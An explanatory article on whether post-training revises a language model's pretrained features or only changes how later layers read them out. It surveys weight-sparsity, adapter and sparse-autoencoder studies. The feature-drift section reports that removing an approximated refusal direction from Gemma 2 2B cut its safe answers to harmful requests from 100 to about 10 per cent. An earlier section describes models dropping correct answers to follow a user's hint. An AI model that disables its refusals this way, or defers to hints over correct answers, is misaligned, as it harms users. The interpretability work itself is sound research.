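# Whether post-training repurposes the features a language model learned in pretraining or only reroutes how they are read out

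## What is the difference between repurposing a feature and rerouting its readout?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers train it in two phases. During pretraining, the network learns to predict text, which produces a base model. During post-training, developers adjust the base model using example answers, judgements of which answers are better, and rewards based on automatic checks, until it works as an assistant or solves problems step by step.

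Post-training changes a model's behaviour a great deal, but its effects inside the network are less obvious. Many studies find that the patterns of internal activity from pretraining mostly stay in place, and that later parts of the network come to use them differently. "Rerouting" describes this as a change in connections. "Repurposing" adds that the old patterns have acquired a new function, and so perhaps that they now represent something else. The two descriptions are easy to confuse, but a claim of repurposing needs a different kind of evidence.

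### The training stages

A network consists of layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. Training changes these weights. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, the network's internal patterns emerge at every layer as training corrects the model's mistakes; nobody writes them by hand.

Pretraining uses an enormous body of text and rewards only the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that this procedure does not penalize a false sentence if it is the likely continuation. A base model therefore continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a base model that is given "What is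 the capital of France?" and continues with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) still trains the model to predict the next token, but on prompts paired with good responses. The model is rewarded for matching the example token by token, and developers often score only the response.

Preference tuning looks at the response as a whole. People, or another model, compare two responses to the same prompt. In the classic method a separate reward model learns from these comparisons to give any response a score r, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model π to maximise

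E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score. The second measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, π_ref, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty applies to outputs, so it does not directly stop internal features from changing. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains on the pairs directly and needs no separate reward model.

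Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards replaces the judge with a program that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem, for example. The program applies fixed rules and gives a binary reward, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026). If it checks only the final answer, a correct answer earns the same reward whatever reasoning led to it. Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, so it rewards the student for matching the teacher, including its mistakes.

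*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a model's training from start to finish. The base model saw up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining, and the reasoning version then went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in that order. For the 32-billion-parameter model, base training took about 47 days and post-training about 9. Other developers mix the stages more. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate expert models for mathematics, coding and other domains, each with SFT and then reinforcement learning, and afterwards distilling them into one model. A feature in such a model has passed through training stages that rewarded different things.

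### Features and readouts

For every token, each layer of the network computes an internal state, a long list of numbers that can be treated as a point in a high-dimensional space called activation space. A feature is a pattern in these states that responds to some property of the input and affects what the model does. Researchers usually look for a feature as a direction in activation space, and the further a state extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects many examples, including a direction in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers increased this feature's activation, the model wrote more about the bridge.

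Whether researchers find a direction depends on which property they look for. Lee and colleagues cite a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers fit to a network's internal states, could distinguish white stones from black ones with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, but reached 99 per cent when distinguishing "my stone" from "your stone". Some features are not directions. In several language models, the days of the week lie on a circle and the numbers in addition problems lie on a spiral. Treating features as directions is therefore a useful approximation.

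A readout turns a feature into behaviour. The simplest case is the last step of the network, where every token v in the vocabulary has its own list of weights, w_v. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, write the token's score as ℓ_v = h · w_v, where h is the final internal state and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. They gave an early checkpoint of Pythia-1B, a small open model, the words "The keys to the cabinet". Its internal state favoured "is" when read out with the checkpoint's own weights, but "are" when read out with the finished model's weights. The state already carried the information needed for the right verb, but the early readout did not yet express it.

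In a wider sense, which matters more for post-training, a readout is any later part of the network that turns a feature into behaviour. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, divides a model's judgement into two steps, an encoding that turns the text into an internal state and a readout that turns that state into an answer. In one experiment, models judged whether statements were true, with and without negation. Probes could decode the truth almost perfectly from every model's internal states, yet several base models answered poorly, and post-training repaired their answers. Laubrock concludes that post-training mainly changes the readout, though in several cases the encoding changed too.

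### Four possible results of post-training

Post-training can strengthen, weaken or gate an existing link from a feature to a later part of the network, or link the feature to a part that did not use it before. Both changes are rerouting, because the feature itself stays the same. Post-training can also change which inputs the feature responds to, or create a new feature.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) give a good example of gating in *Many Biases, One Circuit*. They studied why models abandon a correct multiple-choice answer when the prompt contains a hint such as "I think the answer is B". In most of the models they tested, much of the effect comes from a few attention heads, components that carry information from one token's position to another, and base models already have these heads. Most base models follow such hints in plain text. They rarely do in chat format, partly because they answer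 few questions correctly there and so have few correct answers to abandon. Training one base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a hint, raised its hint-following in chat format to the level of a fully fine-tuned model. A final stage of reinforcement learning increased the effect of hints in 12 of 13 comparisons. But copying the base model's query and output weights for these heads into the post-trained model barely changed its behaviour, which is evidence against the idea that post-training built hint-following into those heads.

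New connections between existing features and answers are easiest to study in very small networks. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) took networks that had learned addition modulo a fixed number p, the arithmetic of a clock face, and trained them on a second task. Some of these tasks, such as (a + b + 7) mod p, need no new features, only a different connection from the old features to the answers. The networks learned them 2.3 to 6.6 times faster than networks trained from scratch. Subtraction requires the network to combine its components differently, and prior training on addition did not reliably help. Networks trained from scratch took 1,410 epochs to learn subtraction, while those that had learned addition took 640 if their addition circuit was concentrated and 1,540 if it was distributed. Training could change all the weights in these experiments, so faster learning alone does not prove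 that only the connections changed.

*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) describes both the revision of old features and the creation of new ones. Ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights distorted the pretrained features from the start and led to worse performance on new data. A schedule with two learning rates left the old features almost unchanged while the network learned the additional one. The training method can therefore help determine which of the four results occurs.

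Repurposing and rerouting are harder to tell apart in a full-sized language model, partly because whether features look unchanged depends on the measure. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) compared internal states before and after SFT. The raw states kept a cosine similarity above 0.96, where 1 would mean identical directions. A sparse autoencoder split each of the same states into a small number of active features, and the similarity between these feature patterns fell as low as 0.557. Crosscoders, which learn one shared dictionary of features for two or more models, are another attempt at this comparison.

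### A toy case

Suppose an internal state has two features. One responds to mentions of weapons and has the value 2. The other responds to requests for instructions and has the value 1. A readout with weights (1, 0) turns this state into a score for refusing to answer:

2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2

Post-training changes the weights to (0.2, 0.9). The same state now gives

2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.3

The link from the weapons feature has weakened, and the instructions feature has gained a link. The feature values are still (2, 1), so someone who recorded only the internal state would see no difference.

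He and colleagues give the general formula. When a state changes by Δh and the readout weights by Δw, the score changes by

Δℓ = Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

In the toy case Δh is zero, so only the middle term is left: 2 × (−0.8) + 1 × 0.9 = −0.7. If training had also moved the state to (1, 2), the three terms would have been −1, −0.7 and +1.7. These cancel and leave the score at 2, so an unchanged output is weak evidence that nothing inside has changed.

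For a case of revision, put the readout weights back to (1, 0) and rotate the direction of the weapons feature instead, from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8). Its value is now 0.6 times the old weapons value plus 0.8 times the instructions value. For the original text this comes to 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, exactly as before. But take a text that asks for instructions and mentions no weapon, with the values (0, 1). The feature used to have the value 0 for this text and now has the value 0.8. It responds to something that it used to ignore. (A rotation that left every response and every effect as it was would be a change of coordinates, not a revision.)

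A readout with weights (0.6, 0.8) on the old features would produce the same scores as the rotated feature for every possible text, so the two changes are equivalent for a single readout. They differ when several later parts of the network use the same feature. Repurposing the feature changes what all of them receive, whereas rerouting one readout leaves the others unchanged.

### Content, function and consumers

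Apart from how internal states are wired, there is the question of what they represent, which philosophers call their content. A state's content determines what would make it correct or mistaken. A belief that today is sunny is correct if today is sunny. If the weapons feature has the content "this text mentions a weapon", it is correct when the text mentions one.

A state misrepresents when it occurs but its content is false. This possibility rules out the simplest account of content, on which a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. If her state represented whatever causes it, it would represent "a cat or a small fox", and Joan would have made no mistake. Correlations between features and inputs have the same problem. If a recipe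 that calls for a sharp knife activates the weapons feature, the correlation alone cannot settle whether the feature misrepresents the knife as a weapon or represents "weapons or kitchen knives".

One influential answer appeals to function. A trait's selected-effect function is the effect that explains, through past selection, why the trait exists or persists. A pineal gland too damaged to secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because earlier pineal glands were selected for doing so. Traits can therefore malfunction, and teleological theories of content use malfunction to explain how representations can be wrong. Most of these theories start from natural selection, but several also allow learning to establish functions, and *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that the optimisation process that trains a language model can do so too. Biologists call the takeover of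 an old trait for a new use exaptation, and some philosophers accept derived functions, which an item gets from the mechanism that produced it.

In the philosopher Ruth Millikan's version of the theory, a representation's content depends on its consumer, the mechanism that uses it to guide what happens next. When a small dark object moves past a frog, the frog's visual system produces a signal and its prey-catching system responds with the tongue. The prey-catching system has the function of getting food, and it does this in the normal way only when the signal coincides with food. So on Millikan's account, the signal represents food, not just a small dark moving object. If content does depend on consumers, post-training that reroutes a feature to new consumers might change the feature's content without changing the feature itself.

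### Why rerouting may or may not be repurposing

Rerouting a feature's readout might also repurpose the feature, but rerouting alone does not establish this. Repurposing requires that an unchanged feature has a new effect and that training favoured that effect. In the toy case, the weapons feature lost most of its influence on refusals and gained no other influence, so it has no new function. In the case of the hint-following heads, the 200 assistant examples contained no hints, so training on them cannot have rewarded following a hint. The behaviour was a side effect of that training, as Gupta and colleagues suggest, so it is not a selected-effect function of the heads.

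*Are language models rational?* (2024), by contrast, argues that fine-tuning can select internal states for their contribution to truthfulness. Truth would then become part of the states' standard of correctness, and states that were not beliefs in the base model could become beliefs. This would be repurposing in the full sense if the states are the same ones as before and training favoured them because they contribute to truthfulness. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) applies "repurposing" more loosely, to any representation that takes on a new role when a network is trained on a new task. Much rerouting would count as repurposing in this looser sense, but this would imply nothing about selected-effect function.

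We cannot distinguish repurposing from rerouting by activations alone, because they do not show how later parts of the network use a feature, as the "is" and "are" example shows. Baker and colleagues observe that comparing patterns of similarity between internal states reveals what information a system could use, but not what it does use. Finding out requires an intervention, such as feeding one model's internal states into the later layers of another. Landau and Keren (2026) make a related argument in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that resemblance between models' activations does not determine what any state represents.

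Interventions reveal how a network is wired now, but not its history. Landau and Keren discuss the philosopher Donald Davidson's Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person created by a chance lightning strike. The copy has none of the person's past, so on a strict selected-effect theory its states have no functions and therefore no content. The same would be true of a network whose weights matched a post-trained model's by luck. Its activations and links would be identical to the model's, but training would not have favoured any of them. The philosopher Nicholas Shea allows the copy's states to acquire content once it starts learning from feedback, but on his account content still depends on history.

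The relevant evidence therefore includes training data, rewards and intermediate checkpoints, which Ettinger and colleagues released for Olmo 3 but most developers of leading models do not release. The systemic theory, the main rival that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, denies that functions depend on history. It holds that a part's function is whatever it currently contributes to the activity of the whole system. A new contribution would then be enough for a new function, and experiments on the finished model could in principle settle the question. Defenders of the selected-effect theory object that the systemic theory has no adequate account of malfunction, which is needed to explain how error is possible.

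## How small are the changes that post-training makes?

If post-training changed little inside a model, the features from pretraining would presumably survive it. Many researchers call post-training "shallow" or "superficial", but they measure different things: how many training examples it needs, how many weights change and by how much, how few trainable parameters are enough, or how much the output probabilities shift. Most of these measurements are weaker evidence about features than they seem.

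### Few training examples

The debate began with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* (2023). According to this hypothesis, a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and post-training teaches it which formats to use with users. To test this, they fine-tuned a LLaMA base model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, with no preference tuning or reinforcement learning. Human judges rated its answers as equal to or better than those of GPT-4, then the leading model, in 43 per cent of cases. The judges also tended to prefer its answers to those of a LLaMA model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

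These judges compared the overall quality of answers, which depends heavily on style. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) instead tested models on mathematics, coding and questions that take several steps to answer. Performance kept rising with the number of post-training examples, following a power law. Post-training also made models better at using new knowledge. Raghavendra and colleagues called the hypothesis an over-simplification at best.

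Part of this dispute is about words, since the original hypothesis does not define "knowledge" or "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with a measure of program length:

C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given a model with weights θ

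The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights. The hypothesis is that for many hard tasks, the shortest program that works is small once a pretrained model is available. Nobody can compute this minimum length, but the length of any working program is an upper bound on it.

Some of these bounds are very low. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the base models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes), not counting standard software libraries, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3's score to 72.2 per cent. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved that model's score. Its post-training data included GSM8K training problems, which may explain some of the difference.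 Still, the result fits the view that post-training makes existing abilities much easier to reach.

Example counts and program lengths measure how much it takes to adapt a model, but they do not limit how its features can change. LIMA's training went through its thousand examples several times, and nothing in the procedure held the features fixed. The shortest good programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues found were mostly prompts, which are an exception because they change no weights. The base model's existing features and connections must therefore be enough for whatever score a prompt achieves. This is evidence about what a base model can do, but post-training may reach the same score in another way.

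### Few changed weights

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released models before and after each stage of training. Reinforcement learning and preference tuning left 68.5 to 96 per cent of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, 86 per cent of the weights stayed the same. They also repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time, and the resulting models were almost identical to those from the first runs.

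The size of the change depends more on the text the model trains on than on the type of training. When Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own correct answers, 91.2 per cent of its weights stayed the same. Preference tuning on unfamiliar text left only about 7 per cent of weights unchanged.

Much of the apparent sparsity comes from rounding. Developers usually run and release models in bf16, a coarse number format in which a weight's stored value changes only if the weight moves by roughly 1/256 of its size. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured this in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. At each step of reinforcement learning, about 99 per cent of the weights kept the same bf16 value, although about 99 per cent had received a non-zero gradient. A weight of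 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 to change its stored value, but a typical step at their learning rate is about 0.000003. Small steps can still add up if the training software keeps a more precise copy of the weights.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their training in float32, a more precise format, and the sparsity disappeared while performance stayed identical. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, corrected the count of unchanged weights for bf16 and still found that reinforcement learning left 36 to 92 per cent of weights unchanged, compared with mostly 0.6 to 18.8 per cent for SFT. But the sparsity largely vanished when they raised the learning rate. They argue that rounding exaggerates a real tendency for reinforcement learning to change certain weights. Five reinforcement learning runs from one starting model, with different data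 and methods, changed overlapping sets of weights. In one middle layer the overlap was about 0.58, compared with about 0.43 expected by chance.

The share of weights that post-training changes depends heavily on how "changed" is defined. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that about 98 per cent of parameters changed in every version of Qwen3-14B it examined, including the one trained with reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) counts a weight as changed only if it moved by more than 1 per cent of the standard deviation of its weight matrix. By that standard, no weights changed in full training of a 14-billion-parameter model or in a smaller update to a 32-billion-parameter model. The share of changed weights is therefore hard to interpret even as a description of the weights.

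### Small changes to the weights

Another approach is to compare the size of the whole update with the size of the weights, usually measured by the norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, compared seven pairs of base and post-trained models with up to 8 billion parameters and found that the norm of the update was between 1 and 13 per cent of the norm of the weights. In the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2, SFT produced an update of 9.8 per cent, while DPO and reinforcement learning each produced less than half a per cent. *GRRR* (2026) likewise found that SFT accounted for most of the change in the weights whenever reinforcement learning followed it.

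Updates of this size can badly damage a model. Altaf added a random update to each weight matrix in the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, the same size as that matrix's real post-training update. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 59.5 per cent to between 4 and 6 per cent. The real update produced a working assistant that scored 64.5 per cent. The size of an update therefore does not show whether it improves or damages the model.

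The directions of an update are also hard to interpret. Altaf trained one model with DPO on real preferences, and another on the same pairs with the better and worse answers swapped in a random half. The first model preferred the better answer in 65 per cent of new pairs, while the second stayed at chance. Yet the two updates had the same size, and their strongest directions overlapped about as much as those of two runs on real preferences.

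A slight change in weights can have a large effect. For example, a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix W whose entries are random with a standard deviation of 0.02 has a norm of about 0.02 × 4,096 ≈ 82. A rank-one update ΔW = uvᵀ, where u and v are vectors of length 1, has a norm of 1, or about 1.2 per cent of the norm of W. This update picks out the part of the input that lies along v and adds a multiple of u to the output.

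For an input x of length 10 that points along v, the update contributes

ΔW x = u (v · x) = 10u

The output therefore shifts by 10. Without the change, W typically turns an input of length 10 into an output of length 0.02 × √4,096 × 10 = 12.8, so a 1.2 per cent change in the weights has moved the output by nearly 80 per cent of its usual length. For an input in a random direction, v · x is typically about 10/64 ≈ 0.16, and the output shifts by only about 1.2 per cent. The norm is a fair guide to the effect on a random input, but it can badly understate the effect on particular ones.

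Counting changed weights would not reveal the problem. Suppose every entry of u and v is 1/64 or −1/64, and the update is half as large. Each weight then moves by about 0.00012, or 0.6 per cent of the standard deviation. No weight would count as changed under the 1 per cent threshold in *What Broke & Why*, but the output for an input along v would still shift by 5.

Real updates spread over many directions. In an SFT run on Qwen2.5-0.5B, Altaf found that the strongest direction held on average 4.2 per cent of an update's squared norm, compared with 0.6 per cent for random noise. At that share, an update of norm 1 would have a size of about √0.042 ≈ 0.2 along its strongest direction, and the shift in the example would be about 2 instead of 10. However, many SFT updates are several times larger than 1.2 per cent. Gradient descent also builds updates from training inputs, so inputs similar to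 those are more likely than random ones to lie along the updated directions.

The rank-one update, with norm 1, can either reroute a feature or revise one, depending on its place in the network. If v is the direction of an existing feature and u is a direction that makes refusals more likely, the update reroutes the feature to refusals. If u is itself the direction of a feature, the update revises that feature, making it respond to inputs along v that it used to ignore.

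Large weight changes are also weak evidence that post-training repurposed a model's features. Zhu and colleagues rotated parts of a model's weights, which changed the numbers in the matrices but not the function the network computes.

### Few trainable parameters

Developers can also freeze the model and train a small add-on called an adapter. The most common is LoRA, which adds a low-rank update to each chosen weight matrix. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a LoRA adapter with 0.27 to 0.49 per cent as many parameters as the base model. On GSM8K and MATH-500, a harder set of mathematics problems, the adapter matched the accuracy of a model trained with reinforcement learning.

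Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. Their method changes a weight matrix W to

W′ = W + UΣ (v₁P₁ + … + vₖPₖ) Vᵀ

Here U, Σ and V describe the strongest directions of W, and the P matrices are random and fixed. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to vₖ, which many weight matrices can share. Reinforcement learning on 13 of these numbers, or 26 bytes, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76 to 91 per cent. SFT, also training 13 numbers, reached 83 per cent.

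Some of that gain may come from learning the answer format, since the untrained model scored 88.2 per cent in another evaluation that Morris and colleagues report. But the method also helped on harder problems. Training 13 parameters raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3 to 50.1 per cent, and training all 7.6 billion raised it to 55.2. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. They also suggest that the knowledge was already in the model and that training mainly changed its style, for example by making its answers longer.

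Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been through post-training, so results like this concern a late addition to it. The same is true of *Tina* (2025), which also trains reasoning with LoRA and starts from a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026) started from a base model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Before training, they picked out the 0.1 per cent of weights to which the model's output probabilities were most sensitive. Reinforcement learning on those weights alone produced 85 per cent of the improvement on MATH-500 that full training did.

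The adapter's 13 trainable numbers can alter every entry of every matrix they apply to, and they do so along each matrix's strongest directions. Zhu and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning tends to avoid those directions. The adapter therefore gets most of the improvement, but probably by changing the weights differently from full training.

Which parameters are trainable matters more. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tests what a base model can gain from changes to its output layer alone. The earlier features stay fixed, so any improvement must come from the final readout. These changes made the model safer and less toxic, but a gap remained on GSM8K and on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that "superficial" need not mean a linear change at the last layer, and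 that other methods give better results with shorter programs. Their objection is fair with respect to program length, but the restriction is still useful for studying features, because it separates gains that need only a new final readout from gains that seem to need changes earlier in the network. Those earlier changes could still either reroute existing features or revise them.

### Small shifts in output probabilities

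*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) introduced a simple way to compare a post-trained model with its base model. The post-trained model writes an answer, and researchers check how the base model ranks each token given the same preceding text. A position is unshifted if its token was the base model's first choice, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower. *The Imitation Game* (2026) found that after supervised fine-tuning on reasoning data, 78.9 per cent of positions were unshifted and 5.5 per cent were shifted. Reinforcement learning changed the base model's choices much less.

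Post-training can improve a model while changing few of its token predictions. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared the full probability distributions of Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning. Under one training recipe, more than 83 per cent of positions showed almost no difference, and under a more restrictive one, more than 98 per cent. As the base model wrote solutions, the team replaced a small fraction of its tokens with the trained model's choices. This recovered the gains from training, and the reverse swap erased them. Even if only 2 per cent of positions differ, a 1,000-token solution has 20 places where the reasoning can diverge.

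But these comparisons measure behaviour, and in the toy case outputs and features could change independently. Shenfeld and colleagues give some evidence that internal changes do not always match changes in outputs in practice. They trained a small image classifier on a new task and measured how much it forgot of an old one. The shift in its output probabilities on the new task accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting, while changes in its internal activity accounted for only 52 to 55 per cent and changes in its weights for 34 to 58 per cent.

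### Which measurements bear on features

Example counts and program lengths measure how much data or information is needed to change a model, and token comparisons measure how much its behaviour changes. Counts and norms of weight changes describe the inside of the network, but they don't show where the changes are or which inputs they affect. A feature is certain to respond as before only if every weight used to compute it is unchanged. Prompting and training only the output layer leave those weights unchanged, but ordinary post-training generally doesn't, because it can adjust weights in every layer.

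Very small adapters provide more limited evidence about features. A direction in the activation space of a 7-billion-parameter model has thousands of entries, and 26 bytes are far too few to specify an arbitrary new one. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's gains from 13 trained parameters must therefore draw heavily on structure that was already there. This is good evidence that many new features weren't needed, at least for this model and these mathematics problems. Training could still have revised old features, because even one trainable number can change how strongly a feature responds or which inputs it responds to. Researchers have to compare the features themselves to find out whether this happens in ordinary post-training.

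## Do pretrained features survive post-training?

Comparing features is harder than comparing weights because nobody has a list of a language model's features. Researchers therefore either move internal states from one model into another and see whether they still work, or learn a dictionary of candidate features and check whether it fits both models. With both approaches, they find that much of the base model's structure survives. They disagree about how much else changes, partly because it is unclear when a feature in one model counts as the same feature in another.

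### Moving internal states between models

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with post-trained versions. They first looked for the places where each model stores facts, using activation patching, which replaces an internal state during one run with a state from another run. They ran the model on a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and recorded its internal state at every layer and token. They did the same for a false statement with a different subject, such as "The city of Seattle is in France". Then they ran the false statement again, replaced a single state with its counterpart from the true statement, and measured

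M = log [P("TRUE") / P("FALSE")]

If M is high, the replaced state carried information that the model used for its answer. Repeating this for every layer and token maps where that information is.

The maps hardly differed between base and post-trained models. Across seven sets of statements, the Llama base model's map correlated with those of its two post-trained versions at 0.979 to 0.998, and results for Mistral were similar. One set came from the data used in supervised fine-tuning, so the match extends to facts included in post-training.

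These correlations may make the maps look more alike than they are. Before comparing the values, Du and colleagues sorted them into 20 bins and set the lower ten to zero, which removes small differences. Even then, the maps differed in some places by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The maps would also look the same if two models stored a fact at the same layer and token but in different formats.

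Patching states from one model into the other is a better test of format. States from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained model, but states from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. Du and colleagues conclude that the base model's representations of facts still work after post-training, and that post-training also develops new ones. The first result shows that the post-trained model's later layers can still use the base model's states, but not that the post-trained model still produces them. The failures in the other direction suggest that it often produces states that are at least partly different.

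Du and colleagues also found that the direction separating true from false statements was very similar in the base and post-trained models, but the refusal direction, which they computed from the difference between harmful and harmless requests, was very different.

### Reusing the base model's dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes an internal state h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

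z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line turns h into a longer list of numbers, z, and the function σ sets nearly all of them to zero. The second line weights the columns of W_dec, which are directions, by the numbers in z and adds them up to get ĥ, an approximation of the original state. Training reduces the error ‖h − ĥ‖² while keeping z sparse. Each direction, together with its activation in z, is an entry in the dictionary and a candidate feature.

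If post-training replaced most features, a dictionary from the base model should describe the post-trained model badly. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*. They replaced a middle-layer state in the chat version of Mistral-7B with a dictionary's reconstruction of it and measured the model's loss, which is higher when it predicts the next token worse. The base model's dictionary gave almost the same loss as a dictionary trained on the chat model. The loss was 1.70 with no replacement and 10.37 with the state set to zero, so a bad dictionary could have raised it substantially.

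The transfer failed for the first 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, whose weights had changed unusually much in post-training. It also failed for extremely large states, which made up less than 1 per cent of the total and occurred mostly at the start of a text or at line breaks. Kissane and colleagues left these states out of their main comparisons. Later studies also found that transfer is common but not universal. In *DLM-Scope* (2026), which examines a model that generates text by filling in masked tokens, the base dictionary transferred at every layer tested except the deepest. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* concludes that transfer depends on the model and on how developers fine-tuned it.

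Post-training can also add new features with only a small change in loss. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which released a large collection of dictionaries for Gemma 2, suggests that fine-tuning reweights old features and adds some chat-specific ones with little effect on next-token prediction. A base dictionary would miss the new features, but its loss would barely change. A result in the appendix of *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) fits this suggestion. Base dictionaries and dictionaries further trained on chat data gave similar losses, but the chat dictionaries reconstructed the refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.98, compared with 0.86 for the base ones. At 0.86, about a quarter of the direction's squared length is missing.

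In *Feature Drift* (2026), Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues separated the effect of post-training from the effect of the text. They trained dictionaries on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, at three depths in each. In the base models, switching from web text to chat text increased the unexplained variance by about 5 per cent. Switching to the chat models, on the same chat text, added only another 2 to 3 per cent. So most of the increase came from the unfamiliar text rather than post-training.

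### Old entries, new activity

A dictionary may describe both models well even if different entries are active in each. Galichin and colleagues checked for this by giving each pair of models the same web text and selecting the tokens where their internal states differed most (cosine similarity below 0.9), typically 13 to 17 per cent of tokens, depending on the layer. The base dictionary still captured much of what had changed in the chat model's states, but the number of entries active in both models was only 0.1 to 0.5 times the number active in either. At a ratio of 0.3, two states with 100 active entries each would share about 46.

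Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, and they studied it more closely for refusals in Gemma 2 2B. For each model, base and chat, they listed the 64 entries whose activity rose most when a request was harmful. Only five entries were on both lists. They then combined the entries on each list to approximate the chat model's refusal direction, and removed that approximation from the chat model while it answered harmful requests. The share of safe answers fell from 100 per cent to about 10 per cent when they used the chat model's list, but only to about 70 per cent when they used the base model's.

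The chat model therefore seems to refuse partly by using directions that were already in the base model's dictionary but responded to other inputs there. Galichin and colleagues call this repurposing, but "revision" is more precise because the inputs to which the directions respond have changed.

However, some of the difference between the lists may be due to the input format. Galichin and colleagues gave the chat model the requests in its chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, and measured its state at the last marker. They gave the base model plain text and measured its state at a line break. The web-text experiment avoids this problem because both models read the same tokens, but it covers only the tokens where the models differed most.

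Drift can also happen quickly. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on four separate tasks and compared dictionary activity at intervals during training. Both the starting model and the model used to train the dictionaries were already instruction-tuned, so the results describe further changes to an assistant rather than the step from base model to assistant. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the similarity of dictionary activity in a late layer fell to 0.740 after 400 examples, more than half the way to its final 0.557. In an early layer it was still 0.874 after all 2,000 examples. On tool use, just 50 examples lowered it to 0.873 in the late layer.

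The high similarity of the raw states seems to contradict this, but raw states can share a large component that carries little information about the particular text. Suppose a state changes from (10, 2, 0) to (10, 0, 2), where the 10 is common to all texts. The cosine similarity is

(10 × 10) / (10² + 2²) = 100/104 ≈ 0.96

If a dictionary subtracts the common component, as Chopra's dictionaries can through a learned offset, only (2, 0) and (0, 2) remain, and their similarity is zero. In this case the informative part of the state has changed completely, but the raw comparison does not show it.

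But a dictionary can also exaggerate a change. Chopra's dictionaries set an entry to zero unless it passes a threshold. If the threshold is 1 and two entries change from (1.05, 0.95) to (0.95, 1.05), the similarity is 0.995 before the threshold is applied and zero afterward, because the values become (1.05, 0) and (0, 1.05). Comparing the drift with the effect of random changes of the same size, as Altaf did for weights, would help show how much of it comes from the threshold.

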